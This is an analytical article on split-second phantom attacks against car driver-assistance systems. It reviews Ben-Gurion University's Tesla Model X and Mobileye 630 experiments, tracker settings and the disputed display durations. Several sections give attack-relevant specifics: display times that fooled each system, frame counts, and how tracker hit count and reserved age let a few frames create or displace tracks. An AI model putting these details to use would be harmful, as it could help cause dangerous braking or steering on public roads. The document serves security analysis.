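# Split-second attacks on vehicle perception: how a display of under half a second can make a car brake, why people miss it, and what evidence remains

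## What a split-second attack is and how a car turns images into braking

A split-second phantom attack shows a vehicle's camera a false image for a fraction of a second, which gives the software time to react but is so brief that people nearby are unlikely to notice. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, staged one on a university road. They put a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television that stood in for a roadside billboard. A Tesla Model X approached the screen with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, controlling its steering and speed. The sign appeared in a corner of the picture, and the car stopped in the middle of the road.

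Autopilot is one of the advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for the driving. In this experiment, the camera worked normally and received light with the shape and colours of a stop sign. Nobody broke into the car. On their project page, *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to detection models that had not been trained to tell real objects from pictures of objects, rather than to a bug in the usual sense.

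### Phantoms and phantom braking

A phantom is a flat image of an object, such as a pedestrian, a car or a traffic sign, that is projected or shown on a screen and that a vehicle treats as the real object. A phantom attack is the deliberate use of a phantom to make a vehicle react, and it is split-second when the image lasts well under a second. The reported durations are closer to hundreds of milliseconds than to the "few milliseconds" that Nassi and colleagues describe. Their own stop sign stayed up for 500 milliseconds. A WIRED article, which Ben-Gurion University, the researchers' university, reposted as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, gives 0.42 seconds as the duration that reliably worked on the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device.

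The term "phantom attack" also covers longer displays. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses it for false lane markings that a projector cast onto a test track for seconds, and *bAdvertisement* (2022) extends "phantom" to signs hidden in printed advertisements.

Phantom braking is braking by an automated system for no visible reason, usually because of an ordinary error rather than an attack. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that had slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers reported that no car came to a complete stop. The agency began with about 300 complaints. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into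 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that after software updates the count fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Truck drivers have described similar events to regulators, with triggers that include the shadow of an overpass and a guardrail on a curve, according to *NHTSA* in the trucking publication Land Line.

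"Phantom braking" describes an event as the people in the car experienced it. A phantom attack is one possible cause, as are shadows and guardrails. The research literature does not always keep the terms apart. For example, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses "phantom braking" for stops that the experimenters provoked by using mirrors to put a false obstacle into a laser scanner's data. An investigator who reads the phrase in a complaint can conclude only that a car braked and that someone saw no reason for it.

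### From light to brakes

A car turns an image on a screen into braking in six stages: exposure, frame, detection, track, decision and actuation. Each stage uses only the output of the previous one, and most of the information in the original scene is lost along the way.

During each short exposure, the camera's image sensor collects light from the scene through the lens and converts it into numbers. The sensor does not record light that arrives between exposures.

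The camera outputs frames, or single still images. At 30 frames a second, a new one arrives every 33 milliseconds. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *TrackShield* that software commonly has 33 to 100 milliseconds to process each frame. A 420-millisecond display therefore spans twelve or thirteen frames at 30 frames a second, but only about four at 10. Each frame records the colour and brightness of every pixel, but contains no measured distance and no label showing whether the light came from painted metal or a television.

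A detector, usually a neural network, receives the frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software drops boxes with low scores, removes duplicates around the same object and passes on the rest. A sign on a pole and a sign on a screen are now two entries of the same form. The list leaves out the surrounding image, which would have let a person see that one of the signs was part of a hamburger advertisement. That context is lost unless another module processes the frame again.

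A detection covers only one frame. To follow objects over time, a tracker keeps a record of each one's position and velocity, called a track. Gu and colleagues describe the steps the tracker repeats for every frame. It predicts where each known object should be now, typically with a Kalman filter (a method that projects past motion forward and corrects the estimate with each new measurement), and matches the predictions to the new detections. An unmatched detection can start a new track, and an unmatched track goes into a buffer of lost objects for a while before the tracker deletes it. ByteTrack, the tracker that Gu and colleagues studied, also uses uncertain detections. A box with a middling score cannot start a track, but it can continue an existing one, because a low score often comes from a real object that is blurred or half hidden.

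Two tracker settings matter for brief images. The hit count is the number of consecutive frames in which an object must be detected before it gets a track, and the reserved age is the number of frames the track survives after detections stop. The reserved age means a car can keep a track for a stop sign after the screen has gone back to the hamburger. The tracker depends on the detector and can't correct its errors, because it has no independent view of the road. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) stresses this dependence and notes that manipulated images can create false tracks as well as break up real ones.

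At the decision stage the software turns tracks into a plan. The simplest case is automatic emergency braking (AEB), a function that brakes by itself when it judges a collision to be imminent. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) uses a deliberately plain version, which brakes when the time to collision falls below a fixed threshold:

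time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

For an obstacle 25 m ahead and a closing speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. At 100 km/h it is 0.9 seconds. The distance and closing speed both come from the track, so if the track is unstable, the braking decision is too.

A driving system that obeys signs plans a stop at a stop sign because traffic rules require it, not because it predicts a collision. The car in the opening case stopped for a sign under Autopilot, which is different from emergency braking for an obstacle. NHTSA likewise found that the Tesla complaints were unrelated to AEB and arose under Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and adaptive cruise control. "The car braked by itself" can therefore refer to several functions with different triggers.

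Many cars also carry radar or other distance sensors, and the software must then settle disagreements between them and the camera. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors and still stopped. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacts even if only the camera detects something, though this is an outside guess about Tesla's code. Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security architecture at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the trick would not have worked on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The Ben-Gurion researchers did not test a car with lidar. Miller's objection seems stronger for a pedestrian projected onto the road, where the laser has no body to hit, than for a sign on a screen, where lidar detects the solid panel but not the picture on it. A stored map of known signs would be a better check for the sign. *SoK*,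 a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), lists the absence of map data among the conditions for a misread sign to disrupt the car's planning.

In the last stage, actuation, the brake controller receives a requested deceleration and produces pressure at the wheels. It does not receive the image or the reason for the request. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². One second of braking at that rate slows the car by 18 km/h.

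Many errors in this chain never affect how the car drives. In *SoK*, an earlier survey of 53 papers, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn that fooling the detector may not fool the car, because the object may be too far away to matter or the tracker may filter out the mistake. When they tested attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. Zhang and colleagues rate attacks by "continuity", from an error in a single frame to an error in every frame, and observe that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Tracking can therefore filter out a flicker that is too short, but it can also fill the gaps in one that lasts just long enough.

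The six stages fit a modular system. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that industry used modular designs almost exclusively. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe newer designs that learn to drive directly from sensor data and may not have a separate list of detections or tracks. They argue that these systems also depend on perception that stays consistent over time.

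### Who is expected to notice an error

The standards body SAE divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For a brief false image, the boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most. Up to level 2, the human drives and watches the road, even while the car steers and controls its own speed. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes this as "You drive, you monitor." At level 3, the system drives, and the human must be ready to take over when prompted. At levels 4 and 5, the person in the car is a passenger while the system is engaged.

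SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. The standard excludes AEB from its scale because AEB acts only briefly, whereas a chart from SAE (2022) lists it as an example of level 0. Under either classification, AEB does not relieve the driver of any part of the driving task.

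Shen and colleagues class Autopilot as level 2, so the driver of the Model X was expected to catch the mistake. When the researchers reported their findings, Tesla replied that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use it that way. Both statements can be true, but neither fully addresses how hard it is for even an attentive driver to tell why the car is braking. The driver can notice the braking and override it, but the cause may be gone before the driver starts to look for it. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), a simulation study, assumes that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to act on an alert or an anomaly, which is five times as long as the stop sign was on the screen.

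### What changes when an attack is short

Most earlier attacks on vehicle cameras made a lasting change to an object's appearance. Researchers put stickers on stop signs so that detectors missed or misread them, and one Chinese team got a Tesla to change lanes by putting cheap stickers on a road. Such an attack has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and lighting change. Ju and colleagues used the changing angle to design a fixed camouflage for a parked or moving vehicle. The camouflage looks different from different angles, so a passing automated car wrongly calculates that the vehicle is cutting in front of it and brakes. It caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases, in tests that used recorded driving scenes and simulated planning software, not a real road.

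A split-second attack relies on how briefly an image appears. The image can be an ordinary stop sign, with no changes to exploit the weaknesses of a particular detector, and its short duration hides it from people as camouflage does in other attacks. Police can photograph a sticker after an attack, but an image on a screen is gone by then. The distinction between split-second and other attacks is not quite sharp, since Zhang and colleagues mention SLAP, a projector attack on sign recognition that switched its projection on and off in short bursts.

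A car's speed in km/h divided by 3.6 gives its speed in metres per second. Multiplying that by the number of seconds the image is visible gives the distance the car travels in that time.

| Duration | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 ms (one frame at 30 a second) | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 420 ms | 5.8 m | 11.7 m | 15.2 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 13.9 m | 18.1 m |
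| 2.5 s (assumed driver reaction) | 34.7 m | 69.4 m | 90.3 m |

These distances are why engineers cannot simply make a car wait before responding to any new object. A 420-millisecond delay would also bring the car 11.7 m closer to a real pedestrian at 100 km/h before it began to brake.

Such an event raises three questions: why the car reacts to something so short, why people at the scene don't notice it or don't understand what they saw, and what evidence remains. Nassi and colleagues say that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. Their claim covers only the roadside, not the billboard's files, the cameras of other cars, or the vehicle's own memory, including the event data recorder that saves a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash.

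## Experiments on commercial driver-assistance systems

Almost everything known about how commercial equipment reacts to brief phantoms comes from one group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. From 2019 to 2021, the group published tests of two products. One was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on with a windscreen camera and a small display, which can warn a driver but cannot brake or steer. The other was the Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer by itself, with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. The published durations range from 100 to 500 milliseconds for what looks like the same effect, and for some of the best-known reactions, nobody has established that the image was brief.

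### Speed-limit signs and the Mobileye 630

The series began with a Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye device. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) drove it in a straight line at about 25 km/h while a projector on a tripod cast a speed-limit sign onto a white screen. They changed one property of the sign at a time. The device still recognised the sign in the wrong colours, and even in black and white, but it recognised none of the seven wrong shapes they tried, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star. They also made 20 drives for every hour of the day and found that the projected sign could work at any hour, but worked best in the evening and at night.

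Another test used speed limits that don't exist. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device does not ignore such signs but reads them as similar real ones. Their results support this only in part. Only six of the 21 projected numbers produced a reading. The device displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, and it read the number 5 correctly. The other 15 numbers, including 43, 150 and 200, produced no reading, so the software evidently rejects some nonexistent speed limits but not all.

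The researchers describe the duration test in only a few lines. A sign displayed for 100 milliseconds fooled the device, and they could not fool it with anything shorter. They suggest that the camera's frame rate is probably the reason. But a camera running at 30 frames a second would capture about three frames in 100 milliseconds, so the frame rate would be a poor explanation by itself unless the software also had to detect the sign more than once. Nassi and colleagues report neither how many attempts they made nor which shorter durations they tried, so the result shows that 100 milliseconds can work, but not how often. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop version by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, repeats the figure without further data.

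For the road demonstration, the team mounted a projector on a drone and cast a sign onto a building as the Renault drove past. The street's limit was 30 km/h, but the Mobileye display changed to 90. The team did not report how long this sign was visible. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* points out that the car did not speed up, because the device is a level 0 system that only informs the driver. The false reading would have been dangerous only if the driver had believed it.

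### A projected pedestrian and projected lanes

In January 2020 the group released a preprint that extended the work to a Model X with HW 2.5. The researchers closed a road with local authorities' permission, set the car's cruise control to 18 mph (29 km/h) and projected a human figure onto the asphalt ahead. The figure was an image of Elon Musk, according to *phantom menace*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A person held the projector because local rules prohibited flying a drone near the road. The car identified the projection as a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph.

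That is a drop of 4 mph (6.4 km/h), which would take a car braking at 5 m/s² a little over a third of a second. It shows that the Tesla braked for an image of a pedestrian that its radar could not have confirmed, but the car did not stop. There is also no good evidence that the image was brief. The researchers presented it as an ordinary phantom attack, separate from their split-second tests, and gave no duration. The WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted describes a Tesla that stopped for a pedestrian shown for a fraction of a second. The run with published speeds supports neither the stop nor the brief display, though the group may have made other runs that it did not write up.

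The same round of tests produced the only reported case in which a phantom from this group made a car steer. The researchers projected lane markings that veered towards the other side of the road, and the Model X followed them towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. A second Ars Technica article, which the university's security centre, Cyber@BGU, reposted as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, adds that the owner braked and took over. Its writer thought the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it, and that the owner had done exactly what a driver using a level 2 system should do. He was more worried by a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the respondents thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

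Neither article gives the duration of the lane projection. The lines must have stayed visible long enough for the car to follow them, and the owner had time to see where it was going and intervene. The projection was a lasting change to the scene, much like the stickers that another team used to make a Tesla change lanes.

The idea that a split-second image can make a car swerve seems to come from later descriptions that merged the two kinds of test. In October 2020 Yisroel Mirsky told WIRED that if someone projected an image or put a few frames into a billboard, the car would "apply the brakes or possibly swerve". Nassi and colleagues presented the paper that prompted the interview at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) that November. Its abstract mentions braking, a sudden stop and false notifications, but not steering. The newsletter item lists swerving, stopping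 and slowing as the reactions of the Tesla and the Renault together, although the Mobileye device in the Renault could do none of these. In their 2021 workshop paper, Nassi and colleagues still listed testing projected lanes on the Mobileye as future work.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes a more recent lane test, in which the projector stayed on throughout an eight-second attack window. No published experiment appears to show a brief display causing a real car to steer.

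### How long a stop sign had to last

The Ben-Gurion team measured how the duration of a projected stop sign affected the Model X. Their projector showed 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. They made 24 videos, one for each duration from a single frame to a full second. In the first video, the sign appeared in one frame of each second, and the other 23 were empty. It appeared in the first frame of the first second, the second frame of the next, and so on through all 24 positions, so that the result would not depend on when in the second the sign appeared. The second video showed the sign for two consecutive frames in each second, which allowed 23 positions. The last video showed the sign for one full second.

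The team projected the videos onto a white screen 2 m in front of the car. For each duration, they calculated the percentage of the sign's appearances that the car detected. The car detected the sign every time it appeared for longer than 416 milliseconds. At 24 frames per second, ten frames last 416.7 milliseconds, so full success evidently began at ten frames. The durations increased one frame at a time, so the actual boundary could lie anywhere between nine frames (375 milliseconds) and ten.

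A rate of 100% sounds stronger than it is, because it depends on the number of attempts. A sign that lasts k frames fits into a 24-frame second in 25 − k positions, so if the team played each video once,

number of presentations = 25 − k

For ten frames that makes 15 presentations, and the car detected all 15. Suppose that the true detection rate was p and that the presentations were independent. The chance of 15 detections in a row would then be p¹⁵. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

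p¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.82

A car that missed almost one sign in five could therefore still have produced the perfect score with a probability of about 5%. For longer displays the design gives even less evidence, since there are fewer positions to try:

| Frames shown | Duration | Presentations | Lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 ms | 15 | 82% |
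| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 18 | 750 ms | 7 | 65% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

A longer display is presumably at least as easy to detect as a shorter one, so the last row does not suggest that the car was bad at detecting a stop sign shown for a full second. The car missed none of the 120 presentations at the 15 durations of ten frames or more. If the detection rate were the same at all these durations, its lower bound would be about 97.5%. But the ten-frame display, which lasts 417 milliseconds, is the hardest of them to detect, so 82% is the safer number to quote for it.

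It is also doubtful that the presentations were independent. They followed one another on the same screen, with only 15 empty frames, or 625 milliseconds, between signs in the ten-frame video and about 0.2 seconds in the 20-frame video. If the car's software kept a record of a sign during the gap, an earlier presentation could have helped it to detect the next one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale measurement of attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, found that these systems often keep a record of a detected sign until the car has passed its position, which a car facing a screen 2 m away never does. It is unclear whether the Model X of 2020 had this kind of memory, and how the team would have told a new detection from a remembered one.

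The test also measured only detection, since the car had no room to drive and so could not brake. The stop sign was 2 m from the bumper, where it fills far more of the camera image than a sign down the road. The 416 milliseconds are therefore the shortest display that the car detected every time under favourable conditions. A moving car might not stop for a display of that length on every approach, and a shorter display might still work some of the time, which is enough for an attack.

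### The stop at the billboard

A Model X with HW 3 stopped for the McDonald's advertisement on the 42-inch television, and its dashboard showed a stop sign.

Of the group's tests, this is the clearest case of a brief phantom controlling a production car, but it is a single reported success, and the published descriptions don't give the number of attempts, the car's speed or its distance from the screen. A widescreen television of that size is only about half a metre high, so the sign in its corner was small and the car was probably close when it reacted. The descriptions also mention no control run with the unaltered advertisement. Without one, it is harder to rule out that the car might have stopped for the television, which the researchers had placed in the road, or for the other car that powered it. The stop sign shown on the dashboard makes it more likely that the car reacted to the phantom,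 as the researchers concluded.

The phantom's reported duration is also inconsistent. Nassi and colleagues' *Demo* describes the phantom as "nine consecutive frames (500 ms)" of the advertisement, but nine frames last half a second only at 18 frames a second, which would be an unusual rate for video. They last 375 milliseconds at 24 frames a second and 300 at 30. The frame count or the time may be wrong, or the advertisement may have played at an unusual speed. The rest of the *Demo* repeats the 500 milliseconds but not the nine frames, so 500 remains the best figure for the road test, though finding the exact duration would require the video file.

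The group also showed the billboard trick to the Mobileye 630, which issued false notifications. There the car itself did nothing, as in 2019.

### Why the published figures disagree

According to the summary on the project page, Autopilot stopped the Tesla in response to a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds on a digital billboard. The group's own description of the road test instead gives 500 milliseconds, and no published measurement supports the 125-millisecond figure.

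The most likely explanation is that someone attached the Mobileye figure to the Tesla. WIRED reported an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla. The researchers made the same distinction in a talk at the 2021 RSA security conference. *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* (Moiseev, 2021), an account of the talk for the security company Kaspersky, gives about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye and about 400 for the Tesla.

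The projector's frame rate also suggests that both figures came from the same frame-by-frame method, applied to two products. At 24 frames a second, 125 milliseconds is exactly three frames and 416.7 is exactly ten. The 2019 tests gave an older figure of 100 milliseconds for the Mobileye, which is compatible with 125 if the later equipment could show a sign for two frames (83 milliseconds) or three, but nothing in between.

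The remaining figures, 0.42 and 0.5 seconds for the Tesla, measure different things. The first, rounded from 416 milliseconds, is the display time at which detection became reliable in the white-screen test. The second is how long the stop sign stayed in the advertisement on the road. News reports confused the two. The Independent, for example, wrote that the sign had appeared over the McDonald's advertisement for 0.43 seconds, which is close to the detection threshold, but the researchers reported 0.5 seconds for that test.

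A Tesla might still occasionally react to a 125-millisecond display, since the threshold for perfect detection is weak evidence of how long a display must last to be detected occasionally. But the figure for a Tesla that stopped on a road is 500 milliseconds.

The table separates the displays that were brief from those that were not, or whose duration nobody reported.

| Test | System | Time visible | Reaction |
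|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign on a screen (2019) | Mobileye 630 PRO | 100 ms was enough | False speed limit on the display |
| Speed-limit sign from a drone (2019) | Mobileye 630 PRO | Not reported | Display showed 90 in a 30 km/h zone |
| Pedestrian on the road (2020) | Model X, HW 2.5 | Not reported, not presented as brief | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Lane markings on the road (2020) | Model X, HW 2.5 | Not reported, long enough to follow | Steered towards the oncoming lane |
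| Stop sign on a white screen | Model X | 42 ms to 1 s | Detected every time above 416 ms |
| Stop sign in an advertisement (2020) | Model X, HW 3 | 500 ms | Stopped |
| Road sign in an advertisement (2020) | Mobileye 630 | About 125 ms, according to WIRED | False notification |

### How Mobileye and Tesla responded

From early May to October 2019, the researchers reported their findings to both companies through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. According to Threatpost, the companies replied that the attacks did not stem from an actual vulnerability.

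The most detailed account of Mobileye's position comes from a 2019 conference call between its executives and a reporter for Ars Technica. The executives rejected the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a human would not recognise as an attack. They also said that this level of image recognition would be good enough for partly self-driving cars, where other inputs such as GPS could contradict a false sign. The reporter objected that the camera had accepted a sign that no human driver would, and that several layers of defence are of little use if each is weak.

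In 2020, Threatpost and the newsletter both quoted Mobileye as saying there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", but the wording probably isn't the company's. Almost the same words appear in the 2019 article, without quotation marks, as the reporter's summary of the call. They may be a fair account of what the executives meant, but they are weak evidence of what anyone at Mobileye said.

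In its first reply, Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car whose internal configuration the researchers had changed by hand. They had switched on an experimental function for recognising stop signs, which was in the firmware but had not been released to customers. The researchers conceded the point and left the stop-sign demonstration out of the January 2020 preprint. They added that they had not influenced the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane, and that the experimental code was no longer in the firmware.

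If the researchers' account is right, Tesla's objection does not undermine the pedestrian and lane tests, but it matters for the stop signs. For the HW 3 billboard test, the group describes only engaging Autopilot, with no change to the configuration. The published description of the white-screen test gives neither the hardware generation nor the software version, so the 416 milliseconds might come from a function that ordinary owners had or from the experimental one. How far the number applies to cars on the road at the time depends on which function it was.

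By October 2020, when the billboard results came out, Tesla had shifted to arguing that Autopilot requires an attentive driver. This argument is about who is responsible for catching the error and doesn't settle whether the camera software should make it.

### Tests since 2021

There appears to be no published repeat of the split-second experiments on a production car of 2025 or 2026. Recent work with similar names differs from those experiments. The lane projection lasted eight seconds and was not tested on a car on sale. *PHANTOM* (2025) concerns anamorphic images, which look right from only one viewpoint. Its driving tests took place in the CARLA driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph and in varied weather and light. The attack reached its peak only once the simulated car was within 6 to 8 m, which *PHANTOM* describes as an advantage because it leaves little room to react. This result depends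 on the car's position and does not show how briefly an image can appear and still work.

The 2024 measurement of commercial sign recognition is the closest thing to a test of newer products. It examined physical attacks on signs and did not vary how many milliseconds an image lasted, but its finding about memory is a reason to repeat the Ben-Gurion experiments. If a car stores a sign until it has passed the sign's location, the length of the display may matter less than whether the sign is stored at all.

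The Tesla and Mobileye figures therefore describe products from 2019 and 2020. Complaints about phantom braking have fallen since then, but that doesn't show whether a current Tesla would stop for an image of a stop sign shown for half a second. A newer system might need a longer or shorter display before it responds.

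## Why a few frames can be enough to trigger braking

The Model X reliably detected a projected stop sign shown for about ten frames, and the Mobileye device reacted to roughly three frames. A driver would see either display as a flicker, but software that receives a new image every 33 milliseconds gets several consecutive observations that agree. Driving software relies on such agreement to tell real objects from mistakes.

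Random detection errors rarely repeat in consecutive frames. Suppose a detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian in one frame out of 10,000. At 30 frames a second it processes 108,000 frames an hour, so a car that braked for every report would brake needlessly about eleven times an hour. If the car waited for two such reports in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, it would brake needlessly about once in 900 hours. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl describe emergency braking as relying on this assumption, that perception errors are rare, short and largely uncorrelated over time.

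A phantom breaks the assumption that errors in separate frames are independent. Its light comes from the same place in every frame while the display lasts, so a detector that mistakes the image for a pedestrian once will probably do so again 33 milliseconds later.

### Hit count and reserved age

The tracker applies the waiting rule through its two settings, the hit count H and the reserved age R. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, quote values that come from a 2018 paper on object tracking:

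H = 0.2 × frame rate

R = 2 × frame rate

At 30 frames a second, H is 6 frames and R is 60. Both settings scale with the frame rate, so the tracker always needs a fifth of a second to accept an object and two seconds to drop it. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this way of adding and dropping objects as common to trackers that work from a list of detections, the kind used in the driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The reserved age is long so that when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the tracker does not have to start again when she comes out on the other side.

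If a phantom is visible for 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames, and the detector finds it in every frame, the tracker confirms it at the sixth frame, about 0.2 seconds after it appears. The phantom disappears at 0.4 seconds, and the tracker deletes the track after 60 frames without a detection, at 2.4 seconds. A phantom shown for 0.4 seconds therefore stays in the tracker as a confirmed object for about 2.2 seconds.

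How long the phantom can affect the car during those 2.2 seconds depends on which tracks the tracker passes to the planning software. In the scheme Ma and colleagues describe, a track without a matching detection is marked "lost". The tracker keeps it in memory but outputs only active tracks, so the planning software would receive the phantom for just 0.2 seconds, from its confirmation until the image disappeared. Jia and colleagues assume instead that a track can influence the car until the tracker deletes it. The 2.2 seconds are therefore an upper limit for this example.

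The hit count is also less clear-cut in practice than in the example, because one missed frame resets it to zero. If the detector finds the phantom in 90% of frames, independently each time, the chance that 12 frames contain six detections in a row is 85%. At 80% of frames, the chance falls to 58%. At these rates, a display must last for many more frames than the hit count before the tracker confirms it almost every time. The Tesla's hit count therefore cannot be inferred from the 416 milliseconds at which its detection became reliable, because the actual setting could be much shorter, with missed frames accounting for the difference.

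In the Mobileye test, the sign appeared for 0.125 seconds, or three or four frames at 30 frames a second. The tracker in the example requires a hit count of six, so it would have discarded the sign. The Mobileye device still showed a false speed limit, so it must have used a different rule.

One possible explanation is a lower hit count. Jia and colleagues write that real deployments use smaller values of both settings, and they also ran their tests with H = 2 and R = 5. The table applies both pairs of values to three displays, assuming 30 frames a second and no missed detections.

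| Display | Track with H = 6, R = 60 | Track with H = 2, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 s | None | From 0.07 to 0.29 s |
| 0.4 s | From 0.2 to 2.4 s | From 0.07 to 0.57 s |
| 0.5 s | From 0.2 to 2.5 s | From 0.07 to 0.67 s |

If a designer lowers both settings, the car reacts to shorter displays, and therefore to more of them, but it also drops each one and recovers sooner.

The other possibility is that the Mobileye software handles signs differently from obstacles. To predict where a pedestrian will be in a second, the software has to estimate their velocity from several frames. A speed-limit sign doesn't move, so one clear frame is enough to read it. A mistake is also less serious, since the device only displays a number. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

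### Moving a track that already exists

A car's perception system starts a new track for a phantom only if it detects the phantom consistently enough. A real car by the roadside already has a track, and Jia and colleagues found that pushing an existing track off course takes fewer frames than creating or erasing one.

In the experiment, a computed pattern on the back of a vehicle made the detector place the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treated the shift as movement and gave the track a sideways velocity. When the detector placed the vehicle correctly again, the track's predicted position had drifted too far away to match. The old track kept moving in the wrong direction until its reserved age ran out, and the real vehicle had no track until the detector had found it for H frames in a row.

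With the longer settings, a parked car could appear to pull out in front of the approaching vehicle for two seconds. If the pattern was on a car ahead in the same lane, that car could be missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds.

On average, two or three disturbed frames in a row were enough. With three, the method succeeded nearly every time, whereas an attack that only erased the vehicle from the detector's output succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Such an attack has to fool the detector for the whole reserved age of 60 frames in a row to erase an object reliably. A single disturbed frame displaced the track in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new measurements relative to its own predictions. Parked cars were easier to displace than moving ones because the false motion differed more from their real motion relative to the camera.

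Jia and colleagues altered recorded video rather than driving a car. They drew 100 clips at random from a public collection of driving footage and picked 20 by hand, ten with parked vehicles and ten with moving ones. They counted an attack as successful when the real vehicle no longer matched any existing track, and did not test whether a car would brake. Their pattern was also designed to shift a detection, unlike an ordinary picture of a stop sign. The experiment shows how sensitive this type of tracker is to a tenth of a second of consistent error, but it doesn't show that a flash from a billboard could produce that error.

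*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a more recent simulation study, follows a similar error into the next stage, the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. The simulated cars share what they perceive with one another, and the attacker sends false positions for a vehicle over three frames. In one case, a vehicle in the next lane seemed about to cut in, and its predicted path came within 2.16 m of the victim. The experimenters assume that any distance under 3 m would trigger emergency braking. The median attack brought the predicted path only to within 3.7 to 4.4 m, however, so three false frames often changed the prediction too little to trigger braking.

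### Signs that outlast their display

A tracker drops an obstacle after a certain time, but many cars remember a traffic sign until they have travelled a certain distance. This makes sense because a speed limit still applies while the driver waits in a queue. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found this spatial memory to be common in commercial systems.

This memory makes a real sign harder to hide, because the car has to detect it only once during the whole approach. It makes a false sign easier to sustain, because one detection may be enough for the error to persist after the display ends. In the previous example, the reserved age extended the effect of a 0.4-second display to at most 2.4 seconds. Sign memory has no such time limit, so the error could last until the car had passed the sign's supposed position.

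No published test appears to settle whether a split-second display can be stored in the memory. Even if a sign is stored, the car may not brake for it, because a car could keep a speed limit on its display but check a stop sign again before acting on it.

The McDonald's experiment provides some evidence of persistence, though the Ben-Gurion team did not present it that way. Their stop sign was visible for 0.5 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² for that long slows a car by 9 km/h, and even 9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, slows it by only 16 km/h. Unless the Model X was approaching very slowly, it must have kept braking after the sign disappeared. Something in the software persisted after the image was gone, perhaps a track, a stored sign, or a plan to stop that no later image cancelled. The published description does not give the car's speed or enough detail to distinguish these possibilities.

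### False obstacles in a simulated car

Ganiuly and colleagues simulated how a braking system responds to a brief false obstacle. Their simulated car used lidar instead of a camera and had an emergency brake that acted when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. In 720 runs without inserted errors, the car braked hard in 6.1%, always for a real hazard, and did not crash in the scenarios for which they report collision results.

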